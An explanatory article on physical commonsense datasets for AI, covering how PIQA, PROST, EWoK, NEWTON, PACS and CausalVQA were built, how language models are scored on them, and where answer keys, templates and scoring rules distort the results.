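# Physical commonsense datasets for AI: how they are built, how models take shortcuts through them, and how to test generalisation

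## What physical commonsense is and how a dataset can test it

Physical commonsense is everyday knowledge of how objects and materials behave and what people can do with them. Even without formal physics, anyone who has lived among household objects expects a dropped vase to break and a ball that rolls behind the sofa to still be there. To test whether an AI system draws the same conclusions, researchers give it a dataset, which here means a large set of questions or videos with answers that the builders count as right.

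*PIQA* (Bisk, Zellers and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which the goal is to make an outdoor pillow. One answer is to blow into a tin can and tie it with a rubber band, and the other is to do the same with a trash bag. Almost everyone chooses the bag immediately, but the choice depends on facts that the question leaves out. A pillow has to give a little under a head. A bag is floppy and swells when blown into, while a can keeps its shape. Thin plastic holds air for at least a night. A rubber band can pinch the neck of a bag shut, but it cannot close the open end of a can. These are presumptions, things people take for granted about an ordinary situation without being told. The two answers differ only in the container, so a system that lacks these presumptions has little else to base its choice on.

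### Naive physics and school physics

The idea of studying physical commonsense in its own right goes back to the computer scientist Patrick Hayes. His "Naive Physics Manifesto" of 1978 proposed describing naive physics, which is what untrained people know about the everyday physical world, in a formal language such as logic. Hayes wanted the description to cover the whole range of this knowledge, including liquids, supports and containers, and to be finished before anyone built a program that used it. Few researchers took up the project in that form.

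Part of the difficulty is that people cannot easily put what they know into words. In their 2015 review, *Commonsense Reasoning and Commonsense Knowledge in Artificial Intelligence*, Davis and Marcus describe the knowledge behind naive physics as largely unverbalised and the reasoning as mostly inaccessible to introspection. They ask, for example, whether a pin stuck into a carrot makes a hole in the carrot or in the pin. The answer is obvious, but the rule behind it is hard to state. A rule about sharp things and holes might also have to cover nails in wood, a spade in the ground and a finger pushed through a knitted mitten, but it would then fail for a pin pushed into water, where the hole fills at once. Davis and Marcus knew of no general way to decide how broad such a rule should be.

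A dataset can test physical commonsense without a complete list of its rules. Its builders need only cases in which people agree on the conclusion, and they check whether the system reaches it. *From Heuristic to Analytic* (Zhang, Storks and colleagues, 2023) defines physical commonsense as people's intuitive rules and concepts for how the world works. It treats physical commonsense reasoning as the use of that knowledge to understand descriptions of physical situations.

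A commonsense question about a falling vase is whether it will break, whereas a school physics problem involves calculating its speed or fall time from a given height. Size and quantity still matter to commonsense (a string has to be long enough to reach), but rough comparisons are usually enough.

People's assumptions about physics can also be wrong. In 1980, The Christian Science Monitor's *Naive physics* reported an experiment in which three psychologists at Johns Hopkins University showed diagrams of balls travelling through curved tubes to 47 students, 32 of whom had completed at least one physics course. The students were asked to draw each ball's path after it left the tube. The correct path is a straight line, because no sideways force acts on the ball after it exits. A third of the students drew the ball continuing to curve after a C-shaped tube, and 51% did so after a spiral one.

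Psychologists disagree about how much such errors show about people's knowledge of physics. Some argue that people know physical laws accurately but that paper diagrams fail to bring out this knowledge. *Grounding Intuitive Physics in Perceptual Experience* (Vicovaro, 2023) reviews the evidence for and against this view. Participants predicted the path of water leaving a curved hose better than that of a ball leaving a curved tube, although the two situations are physically the same, which supports the view. But in another experiment, people walked along holding a ball and tried to drop it on a target on the floor. About half let go directly above the target and missed, because the ball kept moving forward as it fell. More realistic tasks therefore reduce such errors but do not reliably prevent them.

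Dataset builders have to decide whether they are testing physics or what people expect. A system that draws a straight line for the ball's path gets the physics right but doesn't match what half the students expect. The easiest option is to prefer items like the pillow, where physics and popular expectation agree. Items where the two differ, and disagreements between people generally, need a separate procedure.

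### Why text is a poor record of the obvious

Language models learn mostly from text, and people seldom write down what everyone already knows. The resulting mismatch between the world and its description is called reporting bias. *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (Gordon and Van Durme, 2013) measured it by counting phrases in about a trillion words of web text. "Murdered" appeared 2.8 million times and "breathed" 725,000 times, so a reader who judged how common events are by how often text mentions them would conclude that people murder more often than they breathe. "Was late" appeared about fifteen times as often as "was on time".

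Gordon and Van Durme explain this using the philosopher Paul Grice's observation that speakers try to say as much as the listener needs and no more. People mention that a pencil is blue because pencils are not usually blue. They do not mention that solid objects keep their shape or that nobody can walk through a wall. Gordon and Van Durme suspect that some knowledge of this kind is never stated, but some can be inferred from what people do say. For example, the sentence "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break" makes sense only to someone who expects dropped glasses to break.

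It is less clear how much reporting bias limits AI systems. Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022), in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, tested this using the typical colours of objects. "Green banana" is a more frequent phrase in Google's collection of digitised books than "yellow banana", and RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, ranked green first as the colour of most bananas. Larger models avoided this mistake. For objects with one typical colour, choosing the colour word that most often precedes the object's name in the books gives 43.9% accuracy, while the largest GPT-3 model, given five worked examples, reached 82.3%. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the models may have learned from longer passages that state the colour, which their counts of two- and three-word phrases would miss.

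Captions have the same gap. In *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026) estimate that only 0.1% of the captions in LAION-2B, a huge collection of images and text from the web, actually describe where one thing is relative to another, while 3.2% contain the word "black". They tested OpenCLIP models, which score how well a caption fits an image, and found that neither more captions nor bigger models improved performance on spatial relations or on telling "before" from "after". This is good evidence about models trained on such captions, but weaker evidence about AI in general, because OpenAI's o1, a 2024 model in the same comparison, scored 97.6% on the spatial test and 97.0% on the temporal one. OpenAI has not disclosed o1's training data, so outsiders can't tell whether scale or better-chosen data closed the gap. All the models in both studies date from 2024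 or earlier, so their scores don't show how current models perform. The safer conclusion is that reporting bias makes some physical knowledge scarce in ordinary text but doesn't prevent models from learning it.

People rarely write down obvious facts, so dataset builders have to ask for them rather than harvest them from existing text. In a small study, Kamath and colleagues had people caption the same 100 photographs under different instructions. Under the instructions of COCO, an older caption dataset, 2 captions in 100 mentioned something absent from the picture and 2 placed the scene before or after another event. When the instructions explicitly asked for such remarks, the figures rose to 52 and 44.

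### The parts and forms of a dataset

An item is one test case, made up of a question or video, its possible answers and the right answer. In the pillow item, the bag is the right answer and the tin can is the distractor, a wrong answer meant to tempt anyone who has not made the inference. The answer key is the set of answers that the dataset counts as right, and it can contain distributions instead of single choices. CoDa, the colour dataset that Liu and colleagues used, records how people distribute their judgements over eleven colours, so that a carrot is 0.797 orange and 0.023 brown, with the rest spread over other colours.

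Builders usually divide the items into splits. Researchers train a model on the training split, use the development (or validation) split to choose settings and look at errors, and keep the test split for the final score, because a model may have memorised the answers to items it was trained on. PIQA has over 16,000 training items, about 2,000 for development and about 3,000 for testing.

Four forms cover most of the datasets that matter here.

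| Form | What the system receives | What it returns | What the evaluator checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-choice text | A goal or question and two written answers | One of the answers | Agreement with the answer key |
| Question about a video | A clip and a question | A word, a number or a choice | Agreement with the answer key |
| Possible or impossible video | Clips, some showing events that cannot happen | A judgement of plausibility, or a measure of surprise | Whether the impossible clips come out as less plausible |
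| Rating of a generated video | A written description of a scene | A new video | Whether the objects in it behave as they should |

Video questions are the most varied form. In CLEVRER, a dataset of simple colliding objects, they can be about what happened, what will happen next, what caused an event, or what would have happened if one object had been missing. The third form, violation of expectation, comes from infant research, where psychologists test whether babies look longer at an impossible event than a possible one. Unlike the other forms, generated video has no fixed answer to compare with, so people, or a program trained on their ratings, have to judge each result.

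*Benchmarks for Physical Reasoning AI* (Melnik, Schiewer and colleagues, 2023) lists 16 benchmarks (datasets or simulated tasks with a fixed way of scoring). In most of them, the system watches and then answers questions or makes predictions. Five let the system act. In PHYRE, for instance, it places one or two balls in a simulated two-dimensional scene so that two other objects end up touching. Such tasks come closer to using physical knowledge, but they also require some search for the right action, so a system can fail because of poor physical knowledge or poor search.

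### How a language model gets its score

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Evaluators can therefore score a multiple-choice item without asking the model to pick an answer. They place each answer after the question separately and calculate a score from the probabilities the model assigns to that answer's tokens. The answer with the highest score counts as the model's choice.

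When every answer is a single word, the logarithm of its probability is enough, and that is how Liu and colleagues scored the eleven colours. Longer answers raise a difficulty. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each of them below one, so longer answers tend to score worse simply for being long. The usual correction is to take the average per token:

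$$\text{score}(a) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log P(a_t \mid q, a_1, \ldots, a_{t-1})$$

Here *q* is the question, *a* is an answer of *n* tokens, and *a*ₜ is its *t*-th token. Each term is the natural logarithm of the probability of one token, given the question and the answer tokens before it. These logarithms are zero or negative, so a score nearer zero means a more probable answer.

Suppose the question is how to make an outdoor pillow, and take every word as one token. The figures below are invented for illustration.

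| Answer | Tokens | Sum of log-probabilities | Average per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflate a tin can | 4 | −10.0 | −2.5 |
| Blow air into a bin bag and tie it | 9 | −18.0 | −2.0 |

The tin can wins under the plain sum, because the model gives that whole answer roughly 3,000 times the probability of the other. The bin bag wins under the average, with a typical probability of about 0.14 per token against 0.08. The model is the same in both cases, and only the evaluator's arithmetic differs. Averaging has its own weakness, since it favours answers full of stock phrases, whose words are easy to predict ("band" after "rubber"). Evaluators should therefore state which rule they used when they publish a score.

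Alternatively, evaluators can show the model the question with both answers, labelled A and B, and have it write its choice. This works with commercial models whose probabilities are not available, and it lets the model compare the answers, or reason about them at length, before choosing. Evaluators then need a rule for replies that name neither answer, and they should swap the order of the answers to see whether the model keeps choosing the same label. The format can affect scores even when the knowledge tested stays the same. On a counting test, Kamath and colleagues found that every model they tested with written replies did better when it wrote a number within a stated range than when it picked from a list.

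Scores also depend on how much help the model had beforehand. A zero-shot test involves no training on the dataset and no worked examples in the prompt. A few-shot test includes a handful of solved items in the prompt. Across all of CoDa's objects, Google's PaLM model scored 42.6% zero-shot and 64.9% with five examples. A fine-tuned model has had further training on the dataset's own training split. For PIQA, Bisk and colleagues fine-tuned models to score both answers, converted the scores to probabilities, and took the more probable answer. A fine-tuned score is hard to interpret as a measure of physical commonsense, because the model also learns the habits of the people who wrote the thousands of training items.

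These scores mean little without chance accuracy, the share of items that random guessing would get right. Chance accuracy is 50% with two answers, 25% with four and about 9% with CoDa's eleven colours. If the right answers are unevenly spread over the positions, always picking the most common position does slightly better than chance; in PIQA's test split, it scores only 50.4%.

A score well below chance is informative too. Kamath and colleagues gave OpenCLIP models a picture of an object and four captions, each saying that the object did not have a particular attribute. Only one caption was true. Guessing would have scored 25%, but models of five sizes trained on English captions scored between 11.5% and 13.2%, because they tended to ignore "not" and choose captions naming attributes the picture did show.

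## Deciding which physical inferences to test

No dataset covers all of physical commonsense, so builders first have to choose which inferences to test. Four datasets show the range. *PROST* (Aroca-Ouellette, Paik and colleagues, 2021) contains short text questions about dropping, rolling and stacking things. *Elements of World Knowledge (EWoK)* (Ivanova, Sathe and colleagues, 2024) uses matched sentences about physical and social situations. *PACS* (Yu, Wu and colleagues, 2022) uses video clips with sound, and *CausalVQA* (Foss, Evans and colleagues, 2025) uses first-person videos of sport, cooking and bicycle repair.

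| Inference | An item, shortened | Dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Properties and materials | Someone's item is fabric, or it is liquid. Can they fold it or pour it? | EWoK |
| Relative size and weight | A leaf, an egg, an apple and a brick each hit a hockey puck at the same speed. Which sends it farthest? | PROST |
| What an object can be used for | Which is better for cleaning up a watery mess, an old T-shirt or a plastic box? | PACS |
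| Spatial relations | A piano is in front of Ali, who turns left. Which side is it on now? | EWoK |
| Stability and support | Which are easiest to stack: books, balls, eggs or lamps? | PROST |
| Outcome of an interaction | Which loses its shape with the other on top of it, a vase or a ball of paper? | PACS |
| What would have happened otherwise | If the player's ball got away, would there be another one to use? | CausalVQA |

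Object permanence and solidity are not in the table because researchers mostly test them with videos of impossible events.

The rows overlap. To answer the puck question, a system has to know that a brick outweighs an apple and that a heavier object moving at the same speed pushes the puck harder. If it gets the question wrong, nobody can tell from that one item which piece of knowledge it lacked.

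### How a template isolates one inference

A template is a sentence with slots for the words that change. In one EWoK template, somebody has either dropped or lifted an object, and the object is moving either toward the ground or away from it. The program that fills the slots can change only the person, the object or the verb. If a model is right about a dropped spoon but wrong about a dropped crate, the change of object must have caused the error, whereas errors that occur whenever the verb is "lifted" come from the verb.

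EWoK's program restricts which words can fill some template slots. In a template where one object bounces off another, for example, it picks the first object only from those the builders have tagged as able to bounce, such as a ball or a tyre.

### PROST: four objects and a blank

PROST has 18,736 questions generated from 14 templates. They cover ten concepts: direction, mass, height, circumference, whether an object can be stacked, rolled, broken or grasped, and whether a surface lets a brick slide or a ball bounce. Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues chose these concepts because they are well defined and people learn them early by handling objects. There is no training split, so a model can't learn the dataset's patterns from it before the test.

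Most questions name four objects in the first sentence and leave a blank in the second that one of them should fill. In the breakage template, someone drops a glass, a pillow, a coin and a pen from a balcony, and the model has to fill in the one most likely to break.

The program then swaps the objects. It has five breakable ones (bottle, egg, glass, mirror, plate) and five that survive a fall (ball, coin, pen, pillow, shirt). Each question takes one from the first group and three from the second, in every possible order:

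$$5 \times (5 \times 4 \times 3) \times 4 \times 2 = 2400$$

The first 5 is the number of breakable objects to choose from, the bracket counts the ordered choices of three sturdy objects, and the 4 is the number of positions the breakable object can take. The final 2 comes from also asking which object is *least* likely to break. That version needs three breakable objects and one sturdy one, because otherwise it would have three right answers. For mass, height and circumference, the builders put six objects in order (leaf, coin, egg, apple, brick and microwave for mass), so they can use the same list to ask which object has the highest or lowest value.

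The swap still allows a shortcut. In templates such as those for breaking and stacking, the correct answer is always the odd one out in both versions. A model could therefore answer correctly by picking the object that differs from the other three, without reading "most" or "least".

The models of 2021 scored too low for this to matter. Guessing gives 25%. Among the models that had only general training and were scored on all ten concepts, a version of ALBERT did best at 31.8%, while the smallest GPT-2 scored 23.6%. The largest version of UnifiedQA, which had further training on question answering, scored 46.7%, but that excludes the sliding questions because their answers did not suit its format.

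The pattern of errors is more informative than overall accuracy. Across the model families, accuracy averaged 40.0% when the right object came last in the list and 9.0% when it came third. Reversing the question changed accuracy by 17.6 points on average. The smaller version of RoBERTa scored 45.0% on breakage, but its accuracy on the two wordings of the question differed by 89.6 points. Since each wording has the same number of questions, it must have scored about 90% on one and close to zero on the other. A model that always picks a breakable object, whatever the question, would produce this pattern, so the 45.0% may not reflect partial knowledge.

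Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues call PROST trivial for people but did not measure people's accuracy on the questions. Instead, nine people checked the lists of objects. Their agreement was 100% on the orderings by mass, height and circumference, and 94.6% on which objects belong in which group. Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues also concluded that more text and bigger models were unlikely to help much. Their evidence was thin, since the largest model they tested had about three billion parameters.

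### EWoK: one sentence, two contexts

A model can often tell a plausible sentence from an implausible one because the plausible one is more common in its training data. Ivanova and colleagues built EWoK so that this difference in frequency would not help. Each item has two contexts and two target sentences. In the first context, a piano is in front of Ali and Ali turns left; in the second, Ali turns right. In one target, the piano is on Ali's right, and in the other, it is on Ali's left. Each target makes sense after one context and is wrong after the other.

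Writing the contexts as *C*₁ and *C*₂ and the targets as *T*₁ and *T*₂, a model has the item fully right if

$$P(T_1 \mid C_1) > P(T_1 \mid C_2) \quad \text{and} \quad P(T_2 \mid C_2) > P(T_2 \mid C_1)$$

Both sides of each comparison use the same target sentence, so the result doesn't depend on how common or long that sentence is, or on whether the evaluator adds or averages its log-probabilities. A model earns one point for getting both comparisons right and half a point for getting one right, so random guessing scores 50% on average.

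The dataset has 4,374 items in 11 domains, made from 880 templates that the program filled five times each with different names and objects. 1,262 people rated how much sense each combination made from 1 to 5. People scored 95.1%, while the best of 20 openly available models, Falcon-40B-Instruct, scored 80.1%. Llama 3 70B scored 77.5%. Models did best on social interactions and worst on spatial relations. The results for the six domains closest to physical commonsense are as follows.

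| Domain | Average model (%) | Best model in that domain (%) | People (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Material dynamics (folding, pouring) | 81.6 | 88.5 | 91.1 |
| Physical dynamics (rolling, sliding) | 70.6 | 92.0 | 83.3 |
| Physical interactions (dropping, lifting) | 67.2 | 75.9 | 91.0 |
| Material properties (transparent, opaque) | 66.9 | 75.5 | 92.1 |
| Physical relations (bigger, smaller) | 62.7 | 72.3 | 88.6 |
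| Spatial relations (left, right) | 61.5 | 74.9 | 95.8 |

A model beat people in only one domain, physical dynamics, and that result is weak evidence because the domain has only 15 templates. New names and objects should not change the answers, but they moved the overall score of phi-2, a small model, by more than seven points between versions. A difference of a few points between two models may therefore be meaningless. How the models were asked mattered more. Llama 3 70B scored 58.8% when it had to give ratings from 1 to 5, as people did, and ties counted as errors.

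Human participants often accepted that a bakery north of Chao was now south after Chao turned around, although it was still north.

Scores on PROST or EWoK for models from 2025 and 2026 are hard to find, so the figures above describe older models and shouldn't be used to judge current ones. Researchers still use questions of this kind. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) reuses PROST and adds seven tasks built from templates that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote and people checked. Prompts for the new tasks include two solved examples because accuracy was too low without them.

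Recent scores are easier to find for harder questions. In *Planning Takes More Than Token Prediction* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra correctly answered 43.0% of multiple-choice questions about physical plans, compared with 32.8% for GPT-4o, a 2024 model. *Causal Scaffolding for Physical Reasoning* (2026) reports that models that take images and video as input still give plausible but wrong answers to causal questions. Both papers test far more than whether a glass breaks when it falls, so a model could do badly on their questions and still answer nearly all of PROST's correctly.

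### Taking properties from human judgement

A program that fills a template with objects needs data on which ones are heavy, brittle or soft, and people have to supply that data. Forbes and Choi (2017) collected it as comparisons in *Verb Physics*. They noticed that verbs imply physical facts that nobody states. If *x* threw *y*, then *x* is probably bigger and heavier than *y*, and *y* is moving faster. Their comparisons covered size, weight, strength, rigidness and speed.

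Crowd workers saw a frame such as "*x* threw *y*" and first thought of a few things that could fill it. For each property, they then chose whether *x* had more, *y* had more, the two were about equal, or no general relation held. They also compared 3,656 pairs of objects in the same way. At least two of three workers agreed on 90% or more of the object pairs, but all three agreed on only 59% for size and 38% for speed. Forbes and Choi dropped the pairs without a majority and those with no general relation, which left about 2,200 to 2,600 pairs per property.

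Verbs were harder than objects because the same verb frame can have no single right answer about weight. A person can stop a fly with a jar, which is heavier than the fly, or stop a car with a brake, which is much lighter than the car.

For *NEWTON*, Wang, Duan and colleagues (2023) had people rate about 700 household objects, one at a time, on eight properties: malleability, elasticity, stiffness, softness, sharpness, surface smoothness, surface hardness and brittleness. At least four people rated each combination of object and property as low, moderate or high. They kept a combination only if at least three-quarters of its raters gave the same rating and that rating was low or high. This left 2,800 combinations, about half of those possible. The filter makes the answer key more reliable, but it also removes the middling cases, such as moderately soft objects, that people would have to think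 about.

A program used these ratings to generate 160,000 questions of three kinds. The first kind repeats the raters' own question about a single object. The second names a property and asks which of several objects has the most of it. The third describes a situation without naming the property, such as which of four objects should go at the bottom of a backpack, where the answer should be stiff and hard to break. In 2023 tests, GPT-4 scored 49.7% on the first kind, 78.7% on the multiple-choice questions of the second and 87.7% on the third. It was better at choosing an object for a job than at rating an object's properties on the raters' scale. Wang and colleagues give a human figure of 84.4% for the first kind, but this is the raters' average agreement with each other, not a score from a separate test.

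One of the nine situations seems to have the wrong answer. A robot sorts objects by tossing them into bins, and the question is which object to remove. The published template marks the springy, unbreakable object as correct, although that object would survive the toss. GPT-4 scored 50.8% on this situation, its lowest result on any of the nine. If the program used the template as published, every question generated from it has the same mistake.

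### Sound and real video

Some properties are hard to judge by eye. A plastic lemon can look like soft foam, and a ceramic vase can look like painted plastic, but tapping them reveals the material. Yu and colleagues built PACS around such objects. They took clips from ASMR videos, in which people handle things close to a microphone, and had annotators guess the object's material from a single still image. The annotators then watched the whole clip with sound and guessed again. If their answer stayed the same and their confidence did not rise, Yu and colleagues discarded the clip.

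This procedure selects objects that are ambiguous in a still image. It does not separate the effects of sound and motion, because the annotators received both at once. A later test separated them using 243 questions, each comparing two objects. The majority vote of five people was right 96.3% of the time with sound and 90.5% without. Sound therefore removed more than half of the errors, although people could answer most questions without it. The best model of 2022, Merlot Reserve, scored 70.1% with sound and 68.4% without.

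Yu and colleagues also tried to find out whether models failed to recognise materials or failed to reason about them. They kept the same pairs of objects but asked only which was more likely to be made of a given material, such as glass. AudioCLIP, a model that matches images and sounds with text, scored 75.9% on these questions and 60.0% on the original ones, so part of its difficulty was in inferring how an object would behave from what it was made of.

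Foss and colleagues divided CausalVQA by kind of reasoning instead of physical property. The scores below are percentages, and guessing would get 20% of single questions right.

| Kind | What the question is about | Questions | People | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | What the clip shows | 288 | 90.6 | 76.0 |
| Anticipation | What will probably happen next | 208 | 83.5 | 45.2 |
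| Planning | The steps towards a goal, or the reason for a step | 141 | 84.0 | 68.8 |
| Counterfactual | What would have happened if something had been different | 89 | 76.6 | 49.5 |
| Hypothetical | What else could happen in the same setting | 67 | 75.9 | 52.2 |

The descriptive questions serve as a control. Gemini trailed people by about 15 points on them and by 38 on anticipation, so poor visual perception alone can't explain its errors. The size of each gap is less certain. Each question has two wordings, and a model had to answer both correctly, which lowers model scores by 10 to 12 points. No person saw both wordings, so the human scores were not lowered in the same way. Foss and colleagues also ran Gemini with its extended reasoning switched off.

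The labels also need care. The question about the spare ball counts as counterfactual, but a viewer can answer it by spotting another ball on the floor. In a simulation, a builder can check a counterfactual answer by removing an object and running the scene again, whereas with a real basketball game somebody has to judge what would have happened. *CRAFT* (Ates, Atesoglu and colleagues, 2020) used simulated scenes for 58,000 questions, some of them about whether one object caused, enabled or prevented an event.

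Later counterfactual scores are hard to interpret. On the video questions in *Distilling Counterfactual Reasoning from Language to Vision* (2025), Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 41.5%, the much smaller Qwen3-VL 8B scored 60.1%, and GPT-4o scored 6.2%. GPT-4o's score is so low that it may reflect the form of its replies as much as its reasoning.

### Templates or free writing

The best argument for templates is that they help explain a model's errors. RoBERTa's 45.0% on breakage would have looked like a mediocre score if Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues had not been able to reverse every question. Templates also let a builder produce new items with little effort when the old ones have leaked into training data.

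Questions generated from templates are less varied than their number suggests. PROST's 2,400 breakage questions involve ten objects and one situation. Presenting the objects in every order tests whether a model is sensitive to order, but not whether it knows which other objects are fragile. A mistake in a template also spreads to every item made from it, as with the robot in NEWTON. Templates can also produce odd combinations. One EWoK template assumes that a person may be unable to see an object inside a container, which is a poor assumption when the program puts a large cooler inside a car with windows.

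Letting annotators write freely, as PIQA's crowd workers also did, brings in situations that no builder would have listed, but it wastes much of the annotators' work. Foss and colleagues had 16 annotators write 3,764 questions, and fewer than a quarter passed the checks for errors and for questions that a model could answer without the video. The builders also lost control over the mix of question types and ended up with more than four times as many descriptive questions as hypothetical ones.

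For PACS, annotators wrote 1,377 questions about particular pairs of objects. Yu and colleagues then reassigned the questions to other pairs, and people removed the combinations that made no sense. This reassignment matched a question about tying up one's hair with a plastic straw and a piece of paper. People can still answer it, although they are unlikely to have read the answer anywhere.

Templated and freely written items are not interchangeable. When Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues trained UnifiedQA further on PIQA, its score on PROST fell. They suspect that the model was learning PIQA's style and format more than the physics the two datasets share. Templates are better for finding out which inference fails, preferably with many templates per inference and a reversed version of each. To claim that a model has physical commonsense in general, a builder needs freely written items as well,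 and should judge the size of a templated dataset by the number of situations and objects it covers rather than the number of questions.

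## Getting people to write the questions: how PIQA was built

When Bisk and colleagues began collecting PIQA, they asked crowd workers to name a task and a tool for it, with no further guidance. Most workers thought of the usual way to do the task and chose a tool from the kitchen (forks, knives) or the garage (hammers, drills). They rarely considered the hundreds of other things in their homes, such as shower curtains and pavement chalk. Bisk and colleagues attributed this to reporting bias and dropped the open prompt.

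### Starting from a how-to site

For the next attempt, they gave each worker a link to a project on Instructables, a website where users post instructions for everything from cooking to car repair. The projects reminded workers of odd uses for familiar things, such as making a backpack out of duct tape. The links came from six categories: costume, outside, craft, home, food and workshop.

Workers glanced at the project and wrote two tasks it made them think of. The form's instructions were not to summarise the project or use terms that only someone who had read it would understand. Bisk and colleagues asked for two tasks hoping that one would come from a later stage of the project, where the worker would have to describe what was already in place.

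For each task, the worker wrote a goal, a solution and a "trick", which is a similar answer that would fail. In one published item, the goal is to find something lost on the carpet. The solution is to put a hair net on the end of the vacuum cleaner and turn it on, and the trick is to use a solid seal instead. The net catches the object while letting air through, but the seal blocks the air.

The form's instructions were to write subtle tricks and avoid obvious ones, such as replacing cooking oil with motor oil. The same person wrote both answers, so the answers usually had the same topic and similar wording, which leaves a model fewer surface clues. But some workers just added a "not" or changed a number, and items like these may test careful reading more than knowledge of objects.

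### Checking the workers and their items

Before writing anything, workers had to pass a qualification test by telling well-constructed pairs of goals and solutions from overly vague ones more than 80% of the time. Bisk and colleagues then collected items in batches of several thousand and had other workers check them. A button highlighted the words that differed between the two answers, which made the workers faster and more accurate. Workers who often disagreed with the others lost their qualification. Average pay was above $15 an hour.

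Bisk and colleagues also removed items with low agreement. Some of these were correct but required expert knowledge, such as specialist woodworking terms. Removing them does little harm to a test of commonsense, which is meant to cover what most people know. However, it also raises the human baseline, because people will score well on items that were kept because people agreed on them. Bisk and colleagues do not report how much agreement they required or how many items they removed, so the size of this effect is unknown.

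Finally, an automatic filter called AFLite discarded items that simple classifiers could answer from patterns in the text.

### What the finished items look like

PIQA's goals average 7.8 words. Solutions average 21.3 words whether they are right or wrong, so picking the longer answer is no help. The right and wrong answers also share at least 85% of their vocabulary. (Bisk and colleagues put the training split at over 3.7 million tokens, which does not fit these averages. The 16,000 or so training items, at about 50 words each, come to 0.8 million.)

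The training split contains 6,881 different nouns. This suggests that the how-to prompt widened the range of objects, but there is no comparable count for the abandoned first version.

Bisk and colleagues measured how similar the two answers in each item are by counting the word replacements, insertions and deletions needed to turn one into the other. The count is one or two in about 60% of items. Such small differences make errors easier to interpret, because an item whose answers differ only in "water" and "milk" has to depend on the difference between the two liquids.

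### The first results

Bisk and colleagues fine-tuned three language models on the training split.

| | Parameters | Development split (%) | Test split (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 124 million | 70.9 | 69.2 |
| BERT-Large | 340 million | 67.1 | 66.8 |
| RoBERTa-Large | 355 million | 79.2 | 77.1 |
| People | | 94.9 | |

BERT probably came last because AFLite had used BERT's representations of the items to identify the ones that were too easy. The human figure is a majority vote among workers who had scored at least 90% on the qualification test. These workers answered the development items, on which RoBERTa scored 79.2%, 15.7 points lower. The gap is almost 18 points if the human figure is compared with RoBERTa's 77.1%, but that score comes from different items. Bisk and colleagues also give a figure of about 75% for models in the abstract of the published version.

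RoBERTa's accuracy varied with the words that distinguished the two answers, and was close to chance when those words were "before", "after", "top" or "bottom". In one of these items, the goal is to remove strawberry stems quickly. The correct answer is to push a straw through the strawberry from the bottom until the stem pops off. RoBERTa chose the wrong answer, which starts from the top. Both "top" and "bottom" fit a sentence about strawberries, so knowing which words tend to occur together is little help. The correct choice depends on where the stem is and which way the straw pushes it.

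RoBERTa's accuracy was 90% on "spoon", 75% on "water" and 66% on "freeze". Bisk and colleagues suggest that "spoon" is easier because spoons have fewer relevant properties. The usual wrong replacements for a spoon are a fork, a knife or a toothpick, so just knowing that a spoon has no point or prongs often helps. Water can be swapped for milk, alcohol and many other household substances, and each swap fails for a different reason.

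This explanation is plausible, but the figures behind it are rough. About 300 training items differ by "water". If the word is equally common among the 1,838 development items, RoBERTa's 75% comes from about 35 items and has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.75 \times 0.25}{35}} \approx 0.07$$

or 7 percentage points. Some of the 15-point difference between "water" and "spoon" could therefore be chance.

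RoBERTa also had trouble when the correct solution was unusual. For adding feet to a coaster, it chose fixing a board underneath with zip ties and a glue gun over the correct answer, which was to glue on four slices of a glue stick. It did better when the correct answer was ordinary, such as using paper liners to protect a non-stick muffin pan. Bisk and colleagues point out that such answers may have appeared in the model's training data.

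### When the answer key is doubtful

One published item asks how to keep all the clocks in a house accurate. In the first answer, someone at a solar clock shouts out the time while another person adjusts the clocks indoors. The second answer is to replace the wind-up clocks with digital ones and check the batteries once a year. Bisk and colleagues include the item as an example of convenience, where both answers may be technically correct but people prefer one. A model that chooses the solar clock loses the point, just as it would for choosing to seal the end of the vacuum cleaner, even though it has made no mistake about physics.

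Sometimes the marked answer is in doubt. When Bisk and colleagues read the errors on the development split, they found that some "mistakes" were correct, though confirming this took a web search. They don't print any of these cases or say how many there were, but their published item about hard-shell tacos shows how easily a defensible answer can count as wrong. The right answer is to put the beef, cheese and lettuce "into" the shell, and the wrong one is to put them "onto" it. The item is supposed to test whether a model knows that the shell is curved, but a cook who read "onto" would probably still fill the taco properly.

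A model with perfect physical knowledge could therefore score below 100%. A model could also score above the human baseline without having better commonsense. Bisk and colleagues expected this, since models are trained on large amounts of web text, which may include facts that a worker would need to look up.

### Scores since 2020

Fine-tuned models closed most of the gap quickly. HyperAI's *Question Answering On Piqa* leaderboard lists Unicorn, an 11-billion-parameter model from 2021, at 90.1% and DeBERTa-Large at 87.4%. DeBERTa-Large has 304 million parameters, fewer than RoBERTa-Large, so its ten-point lead over that model can't be due to size.

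Testing a model without fine-tuning gives better evidence of what it already knew. *A Systematic Investigation of Commonsense Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Li and colleagues, 2021) tested Gopher, DeepMind's largest model at the time. *OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) proposed a standard way of running such tests and applied it to 15 models, including Meta's Llama 3. The most recent scores come from LLM Reference, a website that copies them from developers' own documents. It lists 21 models, and a model that Baidu released in November 2026 has the highest score.

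| Year | Model | Help from PIQA's training items | How the model answered | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | RoBERTa-Large | Fine-tuned | Scored each answer | 77.1 |
| 2021 | Gopher | None | Likelihood of each answer | 80.5 |
| 2024 | Llama 3 8B | Five worked examples | Likelihood of each answer | 81.6 |
| 2024 | Llama 3 70B | Five worked examples | Chose a letter | 91.6 |
| 2026 | ERNIE 5.5 Flash Base | Five worked examples | Answer had to match the key exactly | 96.0 |

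The fourth column matters a great deal. When Hoffmann and colleagues varied the scoring rule and prompt wording for a 7-billion-parameter version of Gopher, its PIQA accuracy ranged from 62.5% to 78.7%, with the scoring rule making the most difference.

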